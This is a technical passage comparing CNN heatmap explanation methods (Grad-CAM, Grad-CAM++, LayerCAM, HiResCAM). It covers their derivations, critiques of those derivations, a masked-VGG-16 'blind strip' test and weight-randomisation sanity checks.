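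$$\beta^k_{ij} = \frac{\dfrac{\partial^2 Y^c}{(\partial A^k_{ij})^2}}{2\dfrac{\partial^2 Y^c}{(\partial A^k_{ij})^2} + T_k\dfrac{\partial^3 Y^c}{(\partial A^k_{ij})^3}}.$$

This is useless for the raw score of a ReLU network. With the hidden units' states fixed, the score is linear in the activations, so its second and third derivatives are zero and the fraction is 0/0. Chattopadhyay and colleagues therefore set $Y^c = e^{y^c}$, where $y^c$ is the raw score. The first three derivatives of this exponential are $e^{y^c}$ times $g$, $g^2$ and $g^3$, with $g$ short for the ordinary gradient $g^k_{ij}$. The exponential cancels, leaving

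$$\beta^k_{ij} = \frac{g^2}{2g^2 + T_k\,g^3} = \frac{1}{2 + T_k\,g}.$$

Implementations use this formula and set the position weight to zero where the gradient is zero. The formula needs only one backward pass, because the terms called second and third derivatives are the square and cube of the first derivative.

People still choose Grad-CAM++ for its higher derivatives. *MalariAI* (2026), a system that classifies malaria parasites in blood smears, uses it on the grounds that its second- and third-order terms give more accurate weights for each location. Grad-CAM averages each channel's gradients into a single weight, so the paper is wrong to describe it as favouring the location with the highest single gradient.

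The formula only partly fixes the toy example, and how much it helps depends on the size of the gradients. The table gives each channel weight as a fraction of the largest.

| Active positions | Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM++, gradients of 1 | Grad-CAM++, gradients of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.27 | 0.76 | 0.28 |
| 2 | 0.13 | 0.57 | 0.14 |

The small patterns become much brighter when the gradients are 1. When the gradients are 0.01, $T_k\,g$ is at most 0.15, so the denominator is close to 2 for every channel and the weights are almost the same as Grad-CAM's.

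### The VGG-16 results of 2018

Chattopadhyay and colleagues compared the two methods on a pretrained VGG-16 and on a copy fine-tuned on PASCAL VOC 2007. They multiplied each image by its heatmap and ran the network on the result. Average Drop is the average percentage of confidence lost. The other rows give the share of images for which confidence rose, and the share for which confidence fell less with each method than with the other.

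| Measure | ImageNet, Grad-CAM++ | ImageNet, Grad-CAM | VOC 2007, Grad-CAM++ | VOC 2007, Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average Drop (lower is better) | 36.84% | 46.56% | 19.53% | 28.54% |
| Confidence rose | 17.05% | 13.42% | 18.96% | 21.43% |
| Lost less than the rival | 70.72% | 29.28% | 61.47% | 39.44% |

Grad-CAM++ leads everywhere except on confidence increases on VOC 2007. Chattopadhyay and colleagues present the VOC results as further support without discussing the exception.

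Grad-CAM++ beat Grad-CAM in Average Drop on ImageNet by 20.1 points on AlexNet and 9.7 on VGG-16, but by only 1.5 on ResNet-50. This pattern would fit a benefit that comes mainly from handling gradients of mixed sign within a channel, because ResNet-50's global average pooling rules those out. The networks also differ in other ways, so the evidence is only suggestive.

Grad-CAM++ also localised objects better. On VOC 2012, the overlap between bright pixels and the hand-drawn boxes was 0.34 for Grad-CAM++ and 0.33 for Grad-CAM when every non-zero pixel counted. When only pixels above half of the maximum counted, the overlap was 0.28 for Grad-CAM++ and 0.16 for Grad-CAM. The larger gap at the higher threshold suggests that Grad-CAM++ highlights more of the object strongly. Thirteen people with no background in the field then compared maps for 250 images from five classes that the network recognised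 especially well. When asked which map described the object better, they gave Grad-CAM++ 44% of the votes, Grad-CAM 22% and "same" 34%. These votes measure localisation because the question was about the object, although Chattopadhyay and colleagues interpret them as trust in the network.

A larger bright region leaves more of the image visible, which could by itself explain a smaller loss of confidence. Chattopadhyay and colleagues checked this by keeping the same share of pixels for both methods, and found that Grad-CAM++ did at least as well at every share. This is a better comparison than Average Drop, and it suggests that size probably doesn't explain all of Grad-CAM++'s lead.

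### The reply by Lerma and Lucas

Lerma and Lucas (2022), in *Grad-CAM++ Is Equivalent to Grad-CAM with Positive Gradients*, reject the derivation and offer a simpler explanation of the results.

They first object that the starting equation can't determine the position weights. There is only one such equation per class, while the last convolutional layer of VGG-16 has 100,352 positions, each with its own unknown weight. Almost any set of weights can be rescaled to solve the equation. Chattopadhyay and colleagues got a single answer only because they treated the position weights as constants when differentiating, although the weights depend on the activations.

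Lerma and Lucas illustrate the mistake with the equation $\alpha x = x^2$, whose solution is $\alpha = x$. Differentiating both sides as if $\alpha$ were a constant gives $\alpha = 2x$, which is wrong.

The derivation would fail even if the weights were constant, because it leaves out the derivatives that involve two different activations. Differentiating twice also discards linear terms, so adding any linear function of the activations to $Y^c$ changes the equation but not the position weights. The same weights can't satisfy both versions of the equation.

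The exponential is arbitrary as well. Chattopadhyay and colleagues needed a smooth function, and $e^{\lambda y^c}$ is just as smooth for any positive $\lambda$. It leads to

$$\beta^k_{ij} = \frac{1}{2 + \lambda\,T_k\,g}.$$

A very small $\lambda$ makes all the position weights 1/2, so Grad-CAM++ becomes an ordinary average of the positive gradients, while a very large $\lambda$ makes the three channels in the toy example equally bright. $\lambda$ therefore controls how strongly the method corrects for the size of a pattern, and the derivation gives no reason to set it to 1.

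A formula can work even if its derivation is flawed, so the measurements matter more than the derivation. For one sample image and the last convolutional layer of VGG-16, Lerma and Lucas found that most values of $T_k\,g$ lay between −0.2 and 0.15, and most position weights between about 0.48 and 0.53. The weights also clustered around 0.5 over 10,000 images from ImageNetV2, a newer test set for the ImageNet classes. If every position weight is 1/2, the channel weight is half the sum of the positive gradients. Grad-CAM with negative gradients set to zero, which Lerma and Lucas call Grad-CAM⁺, divides the same sum by $Z$ instead of 2, a difference that disappears when the heatmap is rescaled.

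They also found rare position weights as extreme as −1,398,101 and 559,241, which occur when $T_k\,g$ is close to −2, making the denominator nearly zero. They rightly call the formula numerically unstable, but these outliers cannot affect a Grad-CAM++ heatmap for VGG-16. Activations after a ReLU are never negative, so $T_k\,g$ can be near −2 only where the gradient is negative, and the method multiplies position weights by zero there. Where the gradient is positive, the position weight lies between 0 and 1/2.

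This protection disappears in networks whose activations can be negative, such as vision transformers, which process an image as a list of patches. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) reports that Grad-CAM++ collapses on transformers in which every patch can use information from every other patch.

To compare the heatmaps, Lerma and Lucas used the 4,219 ImageNetV2 images for which the network gave the correct class a probability above 0.5. They multiplied each image by each method's heatmap and divided the class probability that resulted from one method by the probability from the other. They then took the geometric mean of these ratios. A value of 1 means the methods did equally well.

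| Comparison | Gradients of the raw score | Gradients of the probability |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM++ against Grad-CAM | 1.24 | 1.27 |
| Grad-CAM⁺ against Grad-CAM | 1.16 | 1.25 |
| Grad-CAM++ against Grad-CAM⁺ | 1.06 | 1.01 |

With gradients of the probability, dropping the negative ones accounts for almost the whole advantage. With gradients of the raw score, it accounts for about 70%, measured on a logarithmic scale. The ratios for single images also vary more with the raw score. The standard deviation of their logarithms is 0.41, compared with 0.11 for gradients of the probability, so with the raw score one method's probability is quite often one and a half times the other's. "Practically equivalent" is therefore a fair description for gradients of the probability but somewhat too strong for the raw score. Softmax gradients are tiny when the network is confident, which would keep $T_k\,g$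 small and the position weights close to 1/2.

Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2023) report a result in *Rethinking Class Activation Maps for Segmentation* that is harder to reconcile with Grad-CAM++ being equivalent to Grad-CAM with only positive gradients. They turned heatmaps from a VGG-16 into object outlines on PASCAL VOC and scored their overlap with the true outlines. Grad-CAM scored 25.31%, Grad-CAM with only positive gradients 26.23% and Grad-CAM++ 20.32%. The last two should have been nearly equal. The gap could come from larger gradients in their network or from the software. For example, a program might add 0.000001 to the denominator $2g^2 + T_k\,g^3$ to avoid dividing by zero. For a gradient of 0.0001, $g^2$ is only a hundredth of that constant, so the position weight falls from about 0.5 to about 0.01, and small gradients contribute almost nothing to the heatmap.

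Lerma and Lucas found programs that drop negative gradients but are still labelled Grad-CAM. Unless they check the code, people comparing "Grad-CAM" with Grad-CAM++ may be comparing two versions of the same method.

### How a suppressed channel becomes highlighted

Suppose a channel has four positions with gradients 1, −3, 0 and 0. Their average is −0.5, so Grad-CAM treats the channel as evidence against the class. Setting the −3 to zero raises the average to +0.25, so the channel then counts as evidence for the class.

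Suppose also that the activations are 1, 2, 0 and 0 and that the head is a single fully connected layer. The first position then raised the score by 1 and the second lowered it by 6. The methods give these values before the final ReLU:

| Method | Position 1 | Position 2 |
|---|---|---|
| True contribution (HiResCAM) | 1 | −6 |
| Grad-CAM | −0.5 | −1 |
| Grad-CAM with positive gradients only | 0.25 | 0.5 |
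| Grad-CAM++ | 0.2 | 0.4 |

Grad-CAM's map is blank, so it misses the small contribution at the first position. The two positive-only methods make the second position the brightest, although that position lowered the score. This is a worse mistake than a blank map for someone trying to find out what the network used.

In VGG-16, up to 49 gradients per channel differ from zero, and a single positive one is enough to make the channel weight positive. Most active channels will therefore have positive weights for most classes, even unlikely ones. No channel can have a negative weight, so the final ReLU has nothing to remove. The map loses a main source of its dependence on the class and comes closer to showing where the channels are active, which is often at the most prominent object. This would explain the better localisation. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* criticises Grad-CAM++ and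 LayerCAM for confusing localisation with explanation, and illustrates the point with a photograph of a cat and a boxer dog. The test class is "yellow lady's slipper", an orchid that the network ranks as the least likely class, and a good map for it should avoid both animals.

With global average pooling, all of a channel's gradients have the same sign, so using only the positive ones cannot change a channel from suppressed to highlighted. Positive-only methods leave out the channels with negative weights, and evidence against the class then no longer offsets evidence for it at the same position.

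Chattopadhyay and colleagues defend the restriction with an experiment in which they included negative gradients in their formula. On VOC 2007, Average Drop rose to 32.43%, worse than Grad-CAM's 28.54%. They conclude that positive gradients are critical, and Lerma and Lucas cite the result in support of their own view. But this version no longer multiplies the extreme position weights by zero, so they can distort the heatmap. It can also reverse the sign of a gradient's contribution. In the example above, the total activation is 3, so the gradient of −3 has the position weight 1/(2 − 9) = −1/7. Their product is +3/7, so strong evidence against the class counts as evidence for it. The experiment therefore shows that the formula handles negative gradients badly, but it does not show that they are uninformative.

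As Eshghi and colleagues point out, Grad-CAM++ also still depends on derivatives, so a saturated head leaves its map as blank as Grad-CAM's.

### LayerCAM: positive gradients position by position

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *LayerCAM*, keep the restriction to positive gradients but don't combine them into one weight per channel. Each positive gradient multiplies only the activation at its own position:

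$$L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \mathrm{ReLU}(g^k)\odot A^k\Big).$$

LayerCAM's formula differs from HiResCAM's only in the inner ReLU. *On Thin Ice* (Zhou, Aghakishiyeva and colleagues, 2025) shows the two side by side. In the four-position example, LayerCAM gives 1 at the first position and 0 at the second, so it doesn't highlight the harmful position.

The two methods can disagree when there are several channels. If one channel adds 50 at a location and another subtracts 50, HiResCAM shows 0 there, but LayerCAM shows 50 because it leaves out the evidence against the class. LayerCAM's values therefore no longer add up to the score, and HiResCAM's proof for a single fully connected layer does not apply to LayerCAM. As long as activations are not negative, LayerCAM's values before rescaling are never lower than HiResCAM's.

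Jiang and colleagues wanted finer maps than the last convolutional layer can provide. VGG-16's third group of convolutions has a 56 by 56 grid, so each cell colours only 4 by 4 pixels. The receptive field there is also smaller, 40 pixels wide compared with 196 in the last convolutional layer.

One weight per channel works poorly in early layers because the channels detect simple patterns that occur all over the image. For example, a channel for vertical edges might have an activation of 5 on both a dog's leg and a fence post, with a gradient of 0.2 at the leg and −0.1 at the post. Grad-CAM averages the gradients over these two positions to get a channel weight of 0.05, so both get the same brightness, 0.25. LayerCAM gives the leg 1 and the post 0. *Weakly supervised semantic segmentation for MRI* (Syed, Anderssen and colleagues, 2023) reports the same reasoning from the LayerCAM paper, that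 a weight for the whole channel picks up background noise in early layers.

These finer maps are not necessarily more faithful, since gradients are a less accurate guide that far from the class score.

To combine layers, LayerCAM first rescales each map $M$, because values in early layers tend to be lower:

$$\hat{M} = \tanh\Big(\frac{2M}{\max M}\Big).$$

A cell at half the map's maximum gets 0.76 and the brightest cell gets 0.96, so moderately bright regions stand out more. Software then enlarges the maps to a common size and merges them.

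Syed and colleagues describe LayerCAM's weights as differences between each gradient and the average gradient, but the standard formula, given in both *Reliable Visualization for Deep Speaker Recognition* (2022) and *Classification and localization of maize leaf spot disease*, uses the gradient itself. A map made from the differences would be blank at the last convolutional layer of a network with global average pooling, because every gradient there equals its channel's average.

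Dong and colleagues tested the use of earlier layers on VGG-16, again by scoring object outlines on PASCAL VOC.

| Method | Last group of convolutions only | All five groups combined |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 25.31% | 21.57% |
| Grad-CAM with positive gradients only | 26.23% | 26.87% |
| LayerCAM | 26.14% | 30.83% |

Grad-CAM maps from the first four groups of layers scored only between 10.13% and 14.03% on their own, and adding them to the map from the last group made the result worse. LayerCAM gained 4.7 points from the same layers. These results support Jiang and colleagues, though only for localisation.

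Dong and colleagues nevertheless dispute that one weight per channel is useless in early layers. These layers improved Grad-CAM slightly after Dong and colleagues removed its negative gradients, and it reached 28.34% when they also discarded the smallest fifth of the positive ones. On photographs of industrial surfaces with defects, this version scored 35.37%, compared with 28.92% for LayerCAM with all five groups. The better method for using early layers therefore seems to depend on the images.

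## A network that cannot see the bottom of the image

Nobody knows in advance which parts of an image an ordinary trained network uses, so when a heatmap highlights an unexpected region, the heatmap may be wrong or the network may really use that region. Taimeskhanov and colleagues avoided this problem by training a network that has no access to roughly the bottom quarter of the image, so any brightness the heatmap shows there is an error.

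### From nine rows of zeros to 54 rows of pixels

Their network is a VGG-16 with two main changes. It has no max pooling after the last convolutional layer, so the first fully connected layer receives the whole 14 by 14 grid of every channel. In that layer, the weights for the lower nine of the 14 rows stay at zero throughout training. With the paper's figure of 256 channels, the layer has about 206 million weights, 132 million of them fixed at zero.

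The nine disconnected rows make up 64% of the grid, but the part of the image that the network cannot see is much smaller, because the five connected rows have large receptive fields. We can trace the lower edge of these five rows back towards the pixels to find how far down their receptive fields extend. At each step back, a convolution adds one row, because a 3 by 3 filter takes in one row below its own position, and a max-pooling step doubles the number of rows.

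| Step, going backwards | Rows that can affect the score | Rows in the grid |
|---|---|---|
| First fully connected layer | 5 | 14 |
| Three convolutions | 8 | 14 |
| Max pooling | 16 | 28 |
| Three convolutions | 19 | 28 |
| Max pooling | 38 | 56 |
| Three convolutions | 41 | 56 |
| Max pooling | 82 | 112 |
| Two convolutions | 84 | 112 |
| Max pooling | 168 | 224 |
| Two convolutions | 170 | 224 |

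The remaining 54 rows of pixels, 24% of the image, cannot affect any class score.

The masked network learned its other weights with the mask in place, and it is a reasonably good classifier. It classifies 66.5% of the ImageNet validation images correctly, and the right class is among its top five for 87.0%. The same network without the mask reaches 71.5% and 90.4%, which matches PyTorch's standard VGG-16. (One figure caption in the paper by Taimeskhanov and colleagues swaps the two networks, but the text and the slides from their talk both give the order used here.) They attribute the small loss to ImageNet's photographs being centred, which leaves enough information in the upper part.

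### Animals above and inside the strip

A heatmap is unlikely to highlight the strip by mistake if the strip contains nothing of interest. Taimeskhanov and colleagues therefore made two sets of 100 test images. Each set has one image for each of 100 animal classes, and each image shows two animals of the same class, one above the strip and one inside it.

They made the first set, STACK-MIX, by placing the top 170 rows of one ImageNet validation photograph above the bottom 54 rows of another photograph of the same class, which leaves an obvious seam. For the second, STACK-GEN, they used ChatGPT and the image generator DALL·E 3 to produce pictures of one animal on top of another of the same kind, then cropped them so that the lower animal was mostly inside the strip.

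They made a heatmap for the class that the network predicted and measured the strip's share of the map's norm:

$$\mu = \frac{\lVert L_{\text{strip}} \rVert_2}{\lVert L \rVert_2},$$

where $L$ is the enlarged heatmap and the norm is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel values. A perfect map scores 0. Because of the square root, the scores are easy to misread. A map that is equally bright everywhere scores $\sqrt{54/224}$, or 49 when multiplied by 100 as in the table, although the strip is only 24% of the image. The last column translates the STACK-MIX averages into the strip's typical brightness (its root mean square) relative to the rest of the map.

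| Method | STACK-MIX | STACK-GEN | Brightness of the strip relative to the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 22.7 | 21.6 | 41% |
| Grad-CAM++ | 28.8 | 28.5 | 53% |
| XGrad-CAM | 23.8 | 22.8 | 43% |
| Score-CAM | 19.9 | 18.5 | 36% |
| Ablation-CAM | 21.0 | 20.8 | 38% |
| Opti-CAM | 32.7 | 32.0 | 61% |
| Eigen-CAM | 51.7 | 55.8 | 107% |
| HiResCAM | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0% |

Opti-CAM searches for the channel weights whose map, when used to mask the image, gives the highest class score. Eigen-CAM uses neither the class nor the head. It takes its channel weights from the first principal component of the feature maps, the pattern that accounts for the most variation in them.

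The two sets agree closely, so the visible seam in STACK-MIX does not explain the methods' errors. The ranking of the methods is less certain. Grad-CAM's scores on STACK-MIX have a spread of 13.4, presumably a standard deviation. With 100 images, the standard error of its average is about 1.3, so the gaps between Grad-CAM, XGrad-CAM and Ablation-CAM could easily be chance. Grad-CAM++'s six-point lead over Grad-CAM is harder to attribute to chance. It is also expected, because Grad-CAM++ ignores negative gradients and so no channel can darken the strip.

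### One weight per channel

All the methods that fail use a single weight for each whole channel. As the worked example for a single fully connected layer showed, this highlights active positions even where the next layer's weights are zero.

Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM have the same problem even though they don't use gradients. Ablation-CAM can correctly find that removing a channel lowers the score, but it applies that finding to every position in the channel. Choosing the weight better can't help, because a channel that detects fur supports the class through the upper animal and is also active on the lower one. The lower animal would disappear from the heatmap only if positive and negative channels happened to cancel at every position it covers.

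HiResCAM's zero can be derived without an experiment, because the gradient is zero wherever the next layer's weights are zero, and so is its product with the activation. The score also doesn't assess the heatmap in the upper 170 rows, so a method that highlighted only the top left corner of every image would score as well as HiResCAM.

Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022) had found the same fault two years earlier with a different construction, in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*. They arranged four photographs in a square, ran each separately through the convolutional layers of a VGG11 or a ResNet18, and gave each its own head, so the score for the top left photograph depended only on that photograph. The bottom right photograph showed the same class but could not affect this score. Across 2,000 maps per method, Grad-CAM highlighted both photographs, and Grad-CAM++, Score-CAM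 and Ablation-CAM also highlighted the disconnected one. LayerCAM, which Taimeskhanov and colleagues left for future work, did not highlight it. Gradient times activation at the last convolutional layer, the product HiResCAM uses, did not highlight it either, apart from some brightness that spread across the borders when the map was enlarged.

This test also included methods that cover parts of the input. Occlusion worked well, because covering a disconnected photograph cannot change the score. RISE, which hides random parts of the image and averages the results, did poorly, because a pixel without influence gets credit whenever it is visible together with one that matters. RISE uses no channel weights, so using one weight per channel is not the only reason a method can highlight something the network ignores.

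Rao, Böhle and Schiele repeated the experiment on deeper networks, including VGG19 and ResNet152, and got similar results (*Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, 2023).

### The theorem for untrained networks

The theorem on random weights that Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved concerns a network with one convolutional layer of $K$ filters and a ReLU, followed by max pooling and a single linear layer. The feature maps have $Z$ positions before pooling and $Z'$ after it. The linear layer's weights for the lower half of the pooled maps are zero. All other weights, including those in the filters, are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance $\tau^2$. If $K$ is greater than 20, the expected Grad-CAM value at position $(i,j)$ satisfies

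$$\mathbb{E}[L_{ij}] \;\ge\; \frac{K-20}{\sqrt{K}}\,\sqrt{\frac{Z'}{16\pi}}\;\frac{\tau^2}{Z}\,\lVert m_{ij}\rVert_2,$$

where $m_{ij}$ is the patch of pixels under the filter at that position. The right-hand side is positive unless the patch is completely black, and it is the same in both halves of the image.

The reason is a symmetry that the ReLU breaks. Hold the filters fixed for a moment, so that the feature maps are fixed too. Each channel weight is an average of random numbers centred on zero, and is as likely to be positive as negative. The weighted sum of the channels at any position is therefore also centred on zero. The final ReLU turns the negative outcomes into zeros and keeps the positive ones, which leaves a positive average:

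$$\mathbb{E}[L_{ij} \mid \text{filters}] = \frac{\tau}{2Z}\sqrt{\frac{Z'}{\pi}}\,\sqrt{\sum_k (A^k_{ij})^2}.$$

The brightness of a Grad-CAM map at a position depends on how active the channels are there, not on whether the linear layer is connected to that position. Disconnecting half of the layer makes the channel weights smaller, but this dims the whole map by the same factor, $1/\sqrt{2}$.

The number 20 comes from Chebyshev's inequality, which the proof uses to average over the filters. The inequality is a general and rather loose bound on how far a random quantity is from its mean, and the number has no significance for how Grad-CAM behaves. The exact expression above is positive even with a single filter, as long as that filter is active.

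The theorem is a weaker result than the experiment. It concerns an average over random networks, and in any one of them a given position in the unseen half has about an even chance of being blank. It also applies only before training. Taimeskhanov and colleagues cite work showing that networks stay close to their starting weights in certain regimes, but a practical classifier's filters learn to detect particular patterns. The masked VGG-16 probably fails for a different reason. Channels that respond to the predicted animal have positive weights, rather than weights of random sign, because of the upper animal, and the lower animal activates the same channels.

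The restriction to one linear layer also matters more than the paper suggests. Taimeskhanov and colleagues defend it by noting that a single layer has been the dominant design since ResNet. But in a ResNet that layer receives the mean of each channel, so it has no separate weights for the lower half that could be set to zero. The theorem applies to heads with a single layer directly on the feature maps, like the one in the skin-lesion DenseNet.

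### The part HiResCAM leaves dark

HiResCAM never highlights the blind strip, but it also misses a large area that the network can see. Its map is zero in the lower nine of its 14 rows. When enlarged to the size of the image, the map is blank from pixel row 89 down, which is 61% of the image. The blind strip only starts at row 171, so the map is also blank for 82 rows, more than a third of the image, where pixels can change the score.

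The enlargement causes this error. HiResCAM's products correctly identify which cells of the grid the head uses, but the software then colours only the patch of image that each cell covers, and the cell's receptive field extends beyond that patch. In the masked network, the lowest connected row of cells is centred on pixel row 72, and its receptive fields reach 98 rows further down. The cells can be visible in the enlarged heatmap, as in the square blocks that Nishankar and colleagues trace to a 7 by 7 map enlarged 32 times.

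Others besides Carmichael and colleagues have criticised this mismatch. It is the subject of *On the receptive field misalignment in CAM-based visual explanations* by Xia, Niu and colleagues (2021), and the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) warns that in the worst case a map gives no credit to the pixel responsible for a prediction. According to the book, training a network to label every pixel requires each cell to describe mostly what lies beneath it, but training a classifier does not.

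The masked network's accuracy suggests that it uses much of the 82-row band, even though pixels at the edge of a receptive field usually have little influence. A pixel in row 100 can reach all five connected rows of cells, but a pixel in row 160 can reach only the lowest, and only through the edge of a cell's receptive field. The centre of the image, where ImageNet's photographs tend to have their subject, is at row 112, well inside the band, so a network that relied almost entirely on the top 88 rows would probably lose more than five points of accuracy. Training with the mask also rewards filters that carry information upwards into the connected rows, which are less useful in an ordinary network.

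Measuring the effective receptive field would settle this. *Dead Pixel Test Using Effective Receptive Field* (2021) measures it by computing the gradient of one cell with respect to every pixel, keeping the positive values, and adding them up over many images. The totals usually form the bell curve that Luo and colleagues found.

*Extending Class Activation Mapping Using Gaussian Receptive Field* (2020) enlarges the heatmap by spreading each cell's value over the image in a bell curve, instead of the usual interpolation between neighbouring cells, and reports more accurate maps. For the masked network, this would move some of HiResCAM's brightness into the band below row 88. A little could also spread into the blind strip, because a bell curve never falls to zero, unless the software cuts it off where the receptive field ends.

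### How far the masked network resembles ordinary ones

The experiment proves that Grad-CAM and its variants can highlight something a well-trained network does not use, which refutes the claim that a bright region must have mattered. But nobody deploys a VGG-16 with most of its first fully connected layer set to zero, so the experiment doesn't show how often or how badly this happens in ordinary networks.

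The problem is probably smaller in practice. The test images place an animal of the predicted class exactly in the region the network cannot see, which is close to the worst case. Ordinary training also uses random crops, which move objects around the image and so encourage the head to give a channel similar weights at different positions. The more similar these weights are, the less misleading their average is. In a network with global average pooling, the weights are identical, so such a region cannot exist unless someone alters the head.

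Rao and colleagues concede that fully disconnected photographs are an artificial setting, so they added a version in which the convolutions run over all four photographs together and only the pooling before each head is local. Information can then leak between neighbouring photographs through the receptive fields, as it does in ordinary networks. The methods performed much as before. This rules out the sharp cut between the photographs as the cause of their results, but each head still ignores most of the grid by design.

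Ordinary heads differ from the masked one in degree. The distances that Draelos and Carin measured on PASCAL VOC show that position-specific weights vary in trained networks even when no one forces them to zero. Something close to a blind strip could also arise when all the training images share a layout. If a fixed camera always shows the same stretch of floor along the bottom edge, that region offers little information for learning useful weights, and weight decay, a routine part of training, would push the unneeded weights towards zero. An object that later appeared on that floor might be highlighted in a Grad-CAM map while hardly affecting the score. No one seems to have measured this, but it is a more realistic concern than a deliberate mask.

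Taimeskhanov and colleagues hoped that their network and images would become a standard check for heatmaps, and planned larger test sets and an extension to ResNets. Two of them have since worked on the general theory in *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (Taimeskhanov and Garreau, 2025), which starts from a set of common axioms. The blind strip tests the one they call sensitivity, which corresponds to the dummy axiom (no credit without influence). The others are conservation and linearity, which requires the credits for a sum of two models to equal the sum of their credits. They prove that for a smooth model, and with an added continuity condition, any method that satisfies these axioms must give roughly the gradient times the input's distance from a baseline. The possible deviation grows with the model's curvature.

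Taimeskhanov and Garreau conclude from this that the axioms are too restrictive, partly because the product has known faults when applied to pixels, such as a tendency to pick out edges. They do not take it as an argument for HiResCAM, which applies the same product to feature maps with a baseline of zero. Of the axioms, they keep only linearity. Their looser framework allows an attribution that credits each feature with the model's output averaged over all values of the other features. A feature with no influence then gets the model's average output instead of zero, whatever value the feature takes. An animal in the blind strip would therefore get no more credit than bare floor, but the strip would not be dark, so the method would fail the 2024 test.

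## Networks with randomised weights

The masked VGG-16 needed special training. A simpler check, which works on any trained network, is to replace the learned weights with random numbers and compute the heatmap again. If the heatmap hardly changes, it can't have depended much on the training. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tried this on Grad-CAM, Guided Grad-CAM and several methods that work with pixel gradients.

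### Random weights and random labels

In the parameter randomisation test, Adebayo and colleagues replaced the weights of the top layer, the one nearest the output, with random numbers and recomputed the map. They then did the same to each next layer down until no trained weights remained. They also randomised single layers while leaving the others intact.

The label randomisation test compares two networks of the same design. One is trained on the true labels, and the other on shuffled labels until it gets more than 95% of them right. Shuffled labels have nothing to do with the images, so the second network can only memorise them, and it does no better than guessing on new images. A map that shows how a network connects images with classes should therefore look different for the two networks.

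They compared maps by the rank correlation of their values, calculated once with signs and once with absolute values. For ImageNet photographs, they also used the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares brightness, contrast and pattern in small windows, and compared edge directions using histograms of oriented gradients (HOG). In their calibration, unrelated random maps scored close to zero on all of these measures.

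### What changed and what did not

Grad-CAM's maps changed when the weights were randomised, and they broke up into more separate patches when the network was trained on shuffled labels. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM gave nearly the same maps however many layers were random. For one network that estimated a child's age from a bone X-ray, the guided backpropagation map was virtually indistinguishable from that of a copy with completely random weights. Adebayo and colleagues concluded that Grad-CAM passes the tests and that both guided methods fail.

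Grad-CAM's pass depends on the measure, though. By SSIM, its maps for the ImageNet network stayed about as similar to the originals as those of the two guided methods. The formula suggests why. For two windows $x$ and $y$, with means $\mu$, variances $\sigma^2$, covariance $\sigma_{xy}$ and small constants $c_1$ and $c_2$,

$$\mathrm{SSIM} = \frac{(2\mu_x\mu_y + c_1)(2\sigma_{xy} + c_2)}{(\mu_x^2 + \mu_y^2 + c_1)(\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2 + c_2)}.$$

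The windows were 5 pixels wide, while one cell of this network's last grid is about 37 pixels wide after enlargement. The heatmap is therefore almost flat within a window, so the variances are much smaller than $c_2$ and the second factor is close to 1 whatever the maps show. Where both maps are dark, the first factor is also close to 1. The high score probably reflects the smoothness of Grad-CAM maps more than their content.

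Cosine similarity can also be misleading. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) reports that after a vision transformer was fully randomised, its built-in maps still had a cosine similarity of 0.963 with the originals, although the brightest tenth of positions overlapped no more than expected by chance.

### The heads of the tested networks

The only network in these experiments with a fully connected head that Grad-CAM could be applied to was a small one for handwritten digits (MNIST) and pictures of clothing (Fashion MNIST). It had two convolutional layers followed by a hidden layer of 1,024 units and ten class scores. The ImageNet network was Inception v3, which in its standard form ends in global average pooling and one linear layer. A third network had no convolutional layers, so it had no feature maps for Grad-CAM.

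On Inception v3, Grad-CAM at the last convolutional layer gives the same map as CAM, so randomising the top layer replaces every channel weight. This made Grad-CAM almost certain to pass the randomisation test, which checks whether the map changes. In the toy network with the classes "dome" and "palace", changing the weights for "dome" from 3 and −1 to −1 and 2 moves the bright area from the top left to the bottom row.

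*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) compares maps from a trained VGG-16 with maps from a copy in which every convolutional and fully connected layer has random weights. The comparison uses rank correlations, computed with absolute values and averaged over 565 ImageNet photographs.

| Method | VGG-16, rank correlation | VGG-16, HOG | ResNet-50, rank correlation | ResNet-50, HOG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
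| Grad-CAM | −0.007 | 0.069 | 0.020 | 0.072 |
| LayerCAM | −0.011 | 0.052 | 0.266 | 0.145 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.180 | 0.129 | −0.502 | 0.151 |

Grad-CAM passes on both networks, at least on average. Positive and negative correlations for single images can cancel, so an average near zero doesn't mean that each pair of maps was unrelated. Grad-CAM++ does worse. Its correlation of −0.502 on ResNet-50 is not a pass, because the random network's map is still partly predictable from the original and tends to be bright where the original was dark. This is probably because Grad-CAM++ has no negative channel weights, which makes its map depend more on where the image activates the channels.

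### How edges get into Guided Grad-CAM

Adebayo and colleagues explain the failure of the guided methods with a network small enough to write down. It slides one 3 by 3 filter over a grey image, applies a ReLU and adds up all the results. Away from the border, the gradient of this sum with respect to the pixel at $(i,j)$ is

$$\sum_{k=-1}^{1}\sum_{l=-1}^{1} a_{i+k,\,j+l}\,w_{kl},$$

where $w_{kl}$ are the filter's weights and $a$ is 1 at positions where the ReLU is active and 0 elsewhere. In an even patch of the image, such as clear sky, all nine positions are usually in the same state, so the gradient is the same from pixel to pixel. It changes where the pattern of active positions changes, which is typically at an edge. The filter doesn't have to be trained for this to happen.

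In a deep network, ordinary gradients also depend on the signs and sizes of all the weights above, so randomising those weights turns the map into noise. Guided backpropagation drops negative gradients, so contributions from above can no longer cancel, and much of what distinguishes one head from another is lost. Its map mostly reflects the pattern of active units, which comes from the image. Adebayo and colleagues also cite an analysis by Nie and colleagues, who found that guided backpropagation partly reconstructs its input. In keeping with this, removing everything but the edges from a photograph left both guided maps looking much the same as before.

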